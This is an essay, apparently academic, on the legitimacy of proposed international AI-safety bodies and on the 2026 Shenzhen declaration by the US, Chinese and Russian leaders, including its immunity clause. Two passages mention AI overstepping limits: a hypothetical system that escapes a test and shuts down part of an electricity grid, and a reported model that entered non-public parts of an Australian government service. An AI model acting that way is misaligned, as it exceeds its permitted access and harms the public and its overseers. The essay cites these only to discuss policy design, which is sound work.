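Integrity requires an institution's conduct to roughly match its stated procedures and aims. Buchanan and Keohane give corruption in the UN's oil-for-food programme for Iraq as an example of what damages a claim to legitimacy. An AI body that promised equal treatment but never inspected its two strongest members would have the same problem.

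An institution has a stronger claim if it passes more of the three tests and passes them more fully, but Buchanan and Keohane give no formula for weighing one test against another.

People also need to know whether an institution meets the standard. Its officials know the most about its performance and have an interest in making it look good. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require the institution to publish reliable information that outsiders can use without unreasonable expense or effort, and to give public reasons for its more controversial decisions. Independent outsiders such as journalists, scientists and campaign groups must be able to check what it publishes and to dispute both its goals and the terms on which it is accountable. Otherwise, an institution that regularly missed its safety targets could lower them and report success.

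Raz asked whether people would act better if they accepted an authority's directives. Buchanan and Keohane add that outsiders must be able to check this and, if people would not act better, to argue for a different arrangement.

### A channel that only passes on warnings

Suppose one of Arvia's AI systems escapes a test and shuts down part of Belmark's electricity grid. Before hearing from Arvia, Belmark thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the shutdown is an attack. It also believes that Arvia would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and a false warning after 30 per cent of attacks.

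If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 40 per cent to (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 18 per cent. If none arrives, it rises to (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 82 per cent. Silence is therefore more alarming than it was before the channel existed.

Now suppose that Arvia understands "serious incident" more narrowly than Belmark does, and sends a warning after only half of its accidents. When Belmark hears nothing, the chance of an attack is then about 48 per cent, but Belmark doesn't know this and still puts it at 82. It could retaliate against an accident because Arvia's officials did not think it worth reporting. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warns of this sort of mistake, pointing out that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree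 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, likewise found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

This is a design problem and has little to do with the right to rule. The channel does not tell anyone what to build, and neither government has announced a penalty for failing to use it. Arvia and Belmark need no more authority to exchange messages than two neighbours need to exchange telephone numbers. Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity still applies in a modest way, because the channel could give people a false sense of safety if both governments praise it without using it.

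Other countries have a better complaint. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing does nothing for Australia after an incident like that. The channel claims no authority over Australia, so it isn't abusing any, but a wider warning system might do more good with little extra effort.

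### A body that decides which tests count

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices, which differs from setting standards. If Arvia's experts show Belmark's how they test for dangerous biological knowledge, Belmark can ignore them. Suppose instead that the two governments set up a board to write a common test, and each agrees to buy only AI systems that pass it. The board then rules in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, because failing its test costs a developer sales to both governments, even though the board has no inspectors and the test is officially voluntary.

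Much of the cost may fall on people outside the two countries. If the test costs $5 million, a company with a billion dollars in revenue can easily afford it, but a laboratory in Kenya with a budget of $8 million probably can't. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, makes a similar point about the safety measures that big American companies favour, which a few well-funded companies could meet most easily. She also reports Pakistan's warning to the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

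Such a board should at least publish its reasons for each test, along with the test's error rates and likely costs, so that the Kenyan laboratory can argue that a cheaper test would be as good. It could not publish everything, since the details of a test for help with biological weapons might help someone make such a weapon. But a few independent specialists could examine the secret parts and report whether the public description is fair. The board should also have to demonstrate, rather than merely claim, that it does better than an existing standards body would.

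### A body that inspects and forbids

A body that can enter a laboratory and stop its work needs a full right to rule. Arvia and Belmark could give it part of that right by signing a pact, but its decisions would also affect people in countries that had not signed.

Suppose the world faces a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year. A council of Arvia and Belmark alone would cut this to 2 per cent. A council of 12 countries that publishes its decisions and hears appeals would be slower and cut it only to 2.2 per cent, but governments could set it up within a year. The larger council is slightly worse on safety but much better on outside scrutiny and the consent of democratic states. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, it would probably be preferable, though someone who gave enormous weight to each fraction of a percentage point could disagree.

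If the larger council would take ten years to set up, the smaller one would have a much stronger claim in the meantime. That claim should weaken once the larger council becomes feasible, so the founders of an emergency body would do well to set a date for reviewing its membership and powers. Otherwise, a body that controls the evidence about the danger can keep declaring that the emergency continues.

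| | Notice channel | Testing board | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Passes on warnings | Decides which tests count | Enters laboratories and stops projects |
| Does it rule? | Hardly | Yes, once something depends on passing | Yes |
| Main need | Clear thresholds and honest use | Published reasons and affordable tests | All the tests, outside scrutiny, appeals and the consent of many democracies |

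### Whether the right to rule is the right place to start

In *Institutional Legitimacy* (2018), the philosopher N. P. Adams challenges the traditional link between legitimacy and a right to rule, on which Buchanan and Keohane built their standard. He thinks it fits too few of the institutions that people call legitimate or illegitimate. On his view, an institution is legitimate if it has a right to *function*, which gives others a duty not to interfere with it, but not necessarily a duty to obey it.

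Adams's account fits the notice channel better than an account of ruling does. Suppose a hacker in a third country jams the line between Arvia and Belmark during the grid failure. He is not subject to the channel's authority or orders, but he plainly does wrong by interfering with it. Adams's account explains more directly why this is wrong.

Buchanan and Keohane could reply that they already allow for this, because they say legitimacy gives people reasons to support an institution or at least not to interfere with it. The criticism shows that their standard starts with too strong a power for bodies that only talk, but it is less damaging when the standard is applied to an inspectorate. Arvia might have a duty not to obstruct inspectors at the border and still ask why it must shut down a project when they say so. The inspectorate's right to function does not answer that question.

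### An authoritarian member with few independent critics

Buchanan and Keohane do not require every member of an institution to be a democracy, so China's membership would not by itself make an AI body illegitimate. A body that excluded China would probably fail the test of comparative benefit, because it could prevent much less harm without one of the two leading AI powers. Chinese people would also lose whatever protection the body offered.

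If the United States and China were the only members, the United States would be the only democracy that had consented to the body. India, Japan, Brazil and the countries of the European Union could object to its decisions but, as non-members, could not withdraw from it. Adding them would do more for its legitimacy than removing China would.

The lack of independent critics is harder to fix. Suppose an inspectorate makes ten serious mistakes a year in Arvia and ten in Belmark. Arvia's journalists and scientists expose six of the mistakes there, while Belmark's expose only one, because people who embarrass the government in Belmark risk prison. Arvians may conclude that the inspectors are biased against them, or that Belmark's laboratories are better run, when the only difference is that Belmark's critics cannot speak freely. The inspectorate also learns less from its mistakes in Belmark,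 because fewer of them are reported.

Outsiders can make up for some of this. Foreign scientists could join inspections, and the inspectorate could take complaints from engineers without telling their government. It could also publish each large data centre's electricity use, which analysts abroad can partly check against satellite images. These measures work much better for checking physical facts than for finding out whether a laboratory's managers ignored a warning, which usually takes an insider willing to talk.

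Authoritarian membership therefore weakens a body's claim at every stage, but this matters more as the body gains powers. A notice channel can work even if no Chinese journalist may write about it, because the American government will learn from the warnings it receives. A testing board can let foreign experts repeat its tests. An inspectorate would fail the standard if Belmark could both veto publication of the inspectors' findings and punish those who disclosed them, since nobody outside the two governments could then tell whether the inspectorate was preventing disasters or protecting its members.

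Democracies keep secrets as well. The American government has not published the framework it uses to examine new AI models before release, although Congress and many organisations have demanded it. In a democracy, however, critics can sue the government and publish their case, even if they may lose. The Center for American Progress report shows that critics have gone to court to compel the framework's release. Chinese state television asked for outside audits of American companies, and Washington could reasonably accept if the same auditors examine Chinese ones.

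### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that comes closer to this standard. The Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to secure during its 2027 G20 presidency, would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Under the US–China channel, each government is asked to tell the other when something has gone wrong, but neither has promised to tell anyone else or let outsiders check what it reports.

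The G20 would also bring the consent of more democracies. Its members include India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, as well as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Australia, also a member, could ask for notice of incidents like the one at its health-statistics service. But the G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant government can weaken a text for everyone. The objection could come from a democracy, since Trump has said he opposes any robust regulation.

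The proposal does not yet specify who would receive the disclosures or who would be independent of whom. A company could disclose an incident to a regulator that keeps it secret, which would help the regulator but not the journalists and scientists Buchanan and Keohane rely on. An auditor paid by the company is less independent than a government institute, but in a one-party state the institute is no more independent than the ministry that runs it. A foreign checker would be more convincing, provided the host government lets them publish.

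Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. One argument for this order is that a country that acts alone may drive developers elsewhere. But Britain is then asking other governments to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require. It could answer complaints about this by inviting foreign inspectors into a British laboratory before the G20 meets.

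## The 2026 Declaration toward Peace: legitimacy for authoritarian signatories

Under the Manchester Compact, governments would let outsiders check their conduct. Eleven days before Burnham proposed it, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for about 90 minutes and adopted a short text in which they told one such group, the judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, to keep within limits.

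The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contain the same four points, though each government lists its own country first in the title. The American version calls Xi "State Chairman", which is closer to the Chinese term, while the Chinese version calls him president.

In the first two points, the three countries commit to reforming the UN and plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum. In the third, the leaders call state consent and respect for the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance", and agree that the Court and "other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction". In the fourth, they repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*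 (Croucher, 2026), published in Newsweek the same day, points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda.

The declaration does not mention AI, although Trump and Xi discussed AI that day. It is still a useful test of what other terms can accompany a survival clause, because the same leaders could include a future AI pledge in a similar declaration.

The declaration doesn't mention Ukraine either. Meduza's *Ukraine clause dropped from Trump, Putin, and Xi’s ‘peace declaration’* (2026) reports that, according to Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, a provision on Ukraine was dropped at Washington's request because its wording was "unfortunate". He did not reveal the wording. If he is right, the American government could get a clause removed because of its wording, but it let the immunity clause stand.

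### Why all three leaders wanted the immunity clause

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States, China and Russia are not members. In March 2023 the court issued an arrest warrant for Putin over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* that five other Russian officials face warrants and that Moscow rejects the allegations.

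Trump, though an elected president, had his own dispute with the Court, so he was not only doing two authoritarian rulers a favour. His administration had imposed sanctions on its judges and prosecutors and then on the Court itself, which the ICC called an assault on the rule of law. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said the Court had "gotten out of control".

A respectable argument for the clause is that Russia never consented to the Court's jurisdiction over its citizens. The Court claims jurisdiction over citizens of countries that never joined it if they commit crimes on the territory of a country that accepts its authority, as Ukraine does. The Court's supporters answer that any country may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and may therefore ask an international court to do so.

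The law on immunity is also mixed, so calling immunity "paramount" takes a side in an unresolved dispute. In 2002 the UN's International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from other countries' criminal courts, partly because ministers have to travel to do their work. But it added that some international courts could still try a serving minister. Under the Rome Statute, the Criminal Court's founding treaty, heads of state are not exempt.

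Croucher doubts that the Americans meant it. In January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York, where he has asked a judge to dismiss the charges because he was Venezuela's head of state. The US government replies that it stopped recognising him as the legitimate president in 2019. Croucher observes that a principle is conditional if it protects only the leaders one recognises.

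### Dealing, recognising and endorsing

Maduro's case depends on the distinction between dealing with a government, recognising it and endorsing it, which also matters for survival pacts. A government can deal with another simply because the other controls something, such as missiles or chips. It recognises the other in law by accepting that it may act for its country, for example by making treaties and sending ambassadors. It endorses the other if it judges that those rulers have a right to rule their people. American diplomats talked to communist China for more than twenty years before the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, and recognition did not commit any American president to the view that the party ought to rule.

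*Recognizing States and Governments* (Naticchia, 2005) distinguishes recognising a state, which gives a political community rights such as territorial integrity and non-interference, from recognising a government, which accepts a particular group as the state's agent. For example, the United States denied that Maduro could speak for Venezuela but never denied that Venezuela was a state.

The nuclear sentence requires only that the parties deal with each other. A president could agree to it with a rebel general who had captured a missile base. The immunity clause assumes recognition, because officials have immunity as agents of a state. But agreeing to it doesn't mean endorsing anyone's right to rule, just as someone can support judges' immunity from lawsuits without approving of their judgments.

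Media coverage can obscure these differences. On the day of the summit, the Russian state outlet Sputnik ran a story headed *Putin, Xi & Trump Share Disdain for ‘Selective Justice’ of ‘Politicized’ ICC* (2026). The headline presented American agreement on a legal principle as support for Putin's view of the Court, which seeks his arrest. It is evidence of how Russian state media used the clause, but not of whether readers were persuaded.

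### Buchanan on which states deserve recognition

Buchanan's standard for international institutions bears on the US–China dialogue. His earlier paper, *Recognitional legitimacy and the state system* (1999), argues that a political entity deserves recognition from other states only if it meets minimal standards of justice towards its own people and outsiders. Buchanan reasons that recognition gives rulers a right against interference, which helps them keep using force within their borders, so those who recognise an unjust regime become accomplices in its injustice.

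Naticchia prefers a pragmatic account, under which states should recognise even an unjust entity if doing so is the best way to promote peace and justice in the world. He argues that Buchanan's original standard, which required some democracy, would exclude too many governments whose help the world needs. Under it, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria would have been ineligible to enforce the UN's sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Kuwait itself, where about 3.5 per cent of the population could vote, would also have failed. Of the 14,020 UN peacekeepers that African countries were supplying in May 2004, only 2,574 came from countries that met even a weaker standard.

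Buchanan later relaxed his view in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). He still wanted international law to aim at justice as well as peace, but he now accepted states that were making credible efforts to meet the standard, allowed some time to develop democracy, and applied the theory only to future decisions about recognition. Naticchia thinks Buchanan conceded the point to him by making these changes.

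China, Russia and the United States had all recognised one another long before Shenzhen, so the declaration did not decide whether any of them should count as a state. A bare survival clause would be acceptable on either account, because it adds nothing to the rights that recognition already gives and may prevent a catastrophe.

The immunity clause is harder to defend on either account. It reaffirms a benefit of recognition without any of the conditions Buchanan wanted to attach. A pragmatist could accept the clause if it were needed to secure nuclear restraint, but there is little sign that it was. Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the same sentence about nuclear war without an immunity clause, and so did the five nuclear powers in 2022.

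*Justice and Recognizing the Rights of States* offers another solution, which is to judge each of a state's rights separately. A government could then accept Russia's power to make a nuclear treaty and its right not to be invaded, while denying that Russian officials are immune from prosecution for deporting children. The Shenzhen text instead combines two unrelated claims, so a leader who wants to endorse the first must also accept the second.

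### Whether the declaration is a rotten compromise

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit asks when an agreement is so bad that nobody should make it, even for peace. He defines a rotten compromise as one that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. The people who suffer are usually not parties to the agreement.

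Margalit rules out few agreements because he values peace so much. He thinks peace can justify giving up a good deal of justice, and that many shabby agreements are worth making. He singles out cruelty and humiliation because morality rests on the idea of a shared humanity, and a regime that treats some people as less than human attacks that idea.

Margalit argues that an agreement can be rotten because of who signs it, as at Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A dignified German democrat might have made the same territorial demand with a flawed but decent argument. But Hitler rejected shared humanity altogether, so any pact with him was rotten. A review in Commonweal notes that Margalit is less absolute about Stalin, whose regime was terribly cruel but did not reject shared humanity in the same way. If a pact with Stalin could be acceptable, the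 identity of the signatories alone does not rule out one with Xi or Putin.

An agreement can also be rotten because of its content. The framers of the US Constitution accepted slavery to form a union and let the import of slaves continue until 1808. Margalit asks whether they could have believed in good faith that the union would help end slavery, and how soon. He sets the limit at about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of people who are suffering now to benefit their descendants. He allows an exception if the agreement is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

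A bare survival clause is not a rotten compromise by this definition. It may save a cruel regime from destruction in a nuclear war, but it also saves the regime's victims and does nothing to maintain the cruelty. It is hardly a compromise in Margalit's full sense, which involves mutual concessions. At worst it is what *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) calls a dirty compromise, one that people ought to make despite the wrong involved.

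The immunity clause comes closer to being rotten, because it helps protect officials from trial for the kind of conduct Margalit has in mind. But the clause did not start that conduct, and Putin was already safe from arrest in Russia and China. People also disagree about whether either government's rule as a whole counts as systematic cruelty and humiliation. Margalit was reluctant to apply his label widely, and in 2009 he declined to apply it even to Iran's rulers.

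The clause looks shabby rather than rotten for now, but that could change if others act on it. The International Commission of Jurists' *Open Letter* (2026), issued with other civil-society groups on 3 December, says the declaration further challenges the Court's authority. It cites reports that several member states are considering limits on the Court's jurisdiction over sitting heads of state. Such limits would let a ruler accused of atrocities avoid trial by staying in office, adding a reason never to leave. Agreeing to them would be much closer to maintaining cruelty than including this sentence in a communiqué.

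The clause may also weaken the survival pledge beside it. Leaders who order a nuclear attack might one day be prosecuted, and immunity removes that deterrent. The deterrent is small, since a leader ready to start a nuclear war is unlikely to think much about prosecution. In an AI pact, the reference to state consent would do more damage, because a government accused of hiding a dangerous system could cite it to refuse an inspection.

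### Whether summits and treaties help authoritarian rulers

Critics often assume that such meetings strengthen authoritarian rulers at home. Some evidence supports this, but none of it comes from safety pacts between rivals.

In *State Visits and Leader Survival* (2021), Matt Malis and Alastair Smith found that foreign leaders who had met the US president were less likely to lose power afterwards. They argue that a public meeting signals American support, which discourages challengers at home. The meetings may not be the cause, since presidents probably prefer to meet leaders they expect to last. The effect may also be smaller for Xi and Putin than for a weak ally, because nobody thinks either depends on American protection.

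Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush used a cleaner design in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021). They studied visits abroad by 15 leaders from nine countries over 11 years, using interviews with 32,456 people in 38 host countries. They compared people interviewed just before a visit began with people interviewed just after. The timing of the interviews was close to accidental, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Approval of the visiting leader was higher in the second group, especially where the news media had covered the visit. This shows that diplomacy can improve a leader's image among foreigners, though they can't remove him from office.

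Signing a treaty can help a ruler even if he breaks it. James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff, in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), found that authoritarian governments that tortured heavily were more likely to sign than those that tortured less. Those that signed lasted longer in office and faced less opposition. They argue that the treaty makes it more dangerous for a torturer to lose power, because he may then face trial, so by signing and continuing to torture, he shows his opponents how far he will go to stay.

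If this explanation is right, a treaty can help a ruler by frightening people rather than by winning their approval. The explanation doesn't extend to a nuclear or AI pledge that doesn't put the ruler at personal risk of prosecution. It also doesn't imply that immunity would weaken a ruler's hold on power, since a ruler safe from foreign courts may still fear his successors.

Approval is hard to measure directly in an authoritarian state. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) that over 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that no answer reveals their view on any one statement. If a poll showed support for Xi rising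 a few points after Shenzhen, the rise could therefore reflect what people thought was safe to say.

These studies make it reasonable to expect a ruler to benefit somewhat from a prominent summit, but they don't show how large the benefit would be or how much would come from the text. Malis and Smith's result concerns meetings, so a carefully worded pact might bring much the same benefit if three presidents announced it in front of cameras.

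### What dissidents gained from the Helsinki Final Act

An agreement can also help a ruler's opponents. On 1 August 1975, 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Moscow had wanted such a document for years because it would confirm Europe's postwar borders. The signatories declared one another's frontiers inviolable and promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. Many people in the West accused President Gerald Ford of approving Soviet control of eastern Europe.

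This was an exaggeration. The Final Act was not a treaty, it allowed countries to change borders by peaceful agreement, and Ford said before he left for Helsinki that the United States still did not recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. But it did give the Soviet leaders a form of acceptance they valued.

In exchange, they accepted a principle on human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and made promises about family visits, travel and information. The signatories also agreed to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others formed a group in Moscow to report breaches. Charter 77, a Czechoslovak declaration with about 240 initial signatories, cited Helsinki and the UN's human rights covenants. The signatory states had arranged follow-up meetings, where Western diplomats could raise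 individual cases.

The human rights commitments did not restrain the Soviet authorities for long. A court sentenced Orlov in 1978 to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by 1982 so few of the Moscow group's members were free that it disbanded. Daniel Thomas nevertheless argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the commitments helped end communist rule. Dissidents clearly used the text, since they named it in their own documents. The evidence that it helped cause the revolutions of 1989 is weaker, because the Soviet economy was also failing and Gorbachev had decided not to send in troops.

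The Helsinki bargain does fairly well on Margalit's test. It gave authoritarian rulers some acceptance, but it also gave their subjects something to use against them, and communist rule in eastern Europe fell within a generation. The Shenzhen declaration also gives such rulers some acceptance, but it gives their subjects nothing comparable. A Russian pacifist could quote its sentence on nuclear weapons when an official threatens to use them, but a political prisoner would have nothing in it to cite. The only individuals whose protection it mentions are state officials.

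### Wording that limits approval

Diplomats have long known how to deal with a government while withholding approval.

| Drafting choice | Example | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| State that signing is not recognition | The 2020 US agreement with the Taliban repeatedly said that Washington did not recognise their "Islamic Emirate" as a state | Publicity from the signing ceremony |
| Let parties sign in different places | East Germany, which Washington did not recognise, signed the 1963 nuclear test ban in Moscow | West German fears that the treaty would look like recognition |
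| Keep to the shared danger | The five nuclear powers' statement of 2022 | Leaders using it to look responsible |
| Add duties that citizens can cite | The Helsinki Final Act | Arrests of the people who cite them |

The Shenzhen leaders could have put the immunity clause in a separate document, which would have let other governments welcome one and reject the other. They could also have attributed the clause to their countries. In the text, "the three countries" will hold the nuclear dialogue, but "the three heads of state" find immunity paramount. Because immunity protects heads of state, among others, this reads like a statement of their own interests.

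It is fair to argue for the clause on the grounds that leaders who fear arrest cannot travel to peace talks, but a promise of safe passage to and from the talks would solve that problem. The drafters of an AI pact could give negotiators and inspectors the same protection and state that nothing in the pact affects the jurisdiction of any court. An authoritarian government might object to that statement, but it would struggle to explain why its survival depended on leaving it out.

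Signing the agreement with little ceremony also helps limit the legitimacy it gives authoritarian rulers. If the aim is to stop an AI accident from starting a war, technical officials can sign it in an ordinary conference room. But subordinates may take the pledge more seriously when their leader commits to it publicly, so cutting the ceremony may also make the agreement less effective.

### Refusing to sign also has victims

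A bare survival pact with an authoritarian ruler would also protect the ruler's subjects, who did not choose their government and would die in the catastrophe too. Someone who thinks it wrong to give such a ruler any approval may want to refuse even this pact, but refusing would keep the subjects in danger, which is hard to reconcile with concern for them.

Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, hesitantly took a similar view. After he said that people must never make rotten compromises, an audience member asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons. He answered that a deal might be permissible, depending on how far the weapons amounted to coercion. If they did not, there should be no deal. He admitted he had no general rule and would judge case by case. An AI system that nobody controls raises the same difficulty, although the pressure to agree need not come from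 anyone's threat.

The strength of the reply depends on how much the pact would achieve. Suppose Belmark, the invented one-party state, has 40 million people, and a pact with inspections would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all from 2 to 1 per cent over ten years. That saves 400,000 lives on average. Suppose also that the approval conveyed by the pact makes the regime 5 percentage points more likely to last the decade, and that the regime would kill 20,000 people in that time. The approval then leads to 1,000 deaths on average. On these figures, refusing to sign would be a terrible mistake, even for someone who cared only about Belmark's people.

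Now suppose the pact only repeats an old sentence and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. It saves 400 lives on average within Belmark, fewer than the number lost because of the approval. People abroad would also be a little safer, which might still justify signing, but signing is no longer obviously right. A weak pledge announced with great ceremony is therefore the easiest kind to criticise. The sentence on nuclear weapons in the Shenzhen declaration is close to such a pledge, since it sets no limits on weapons and no date for talks.

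The reply does not justify the immunity clause. Adding the clause to the inspection pact would save none of the 400,000 lives and might lead the regime to kill more people. Arvia would have a reason to accept it only if Belmark refused to sign without it. In that case, Belmark's rulers would be putting their own people at risk to protect themselves from prosecution, and Arvia might have to agree while saying publicly that Belmark had made the clause a condition of signing.
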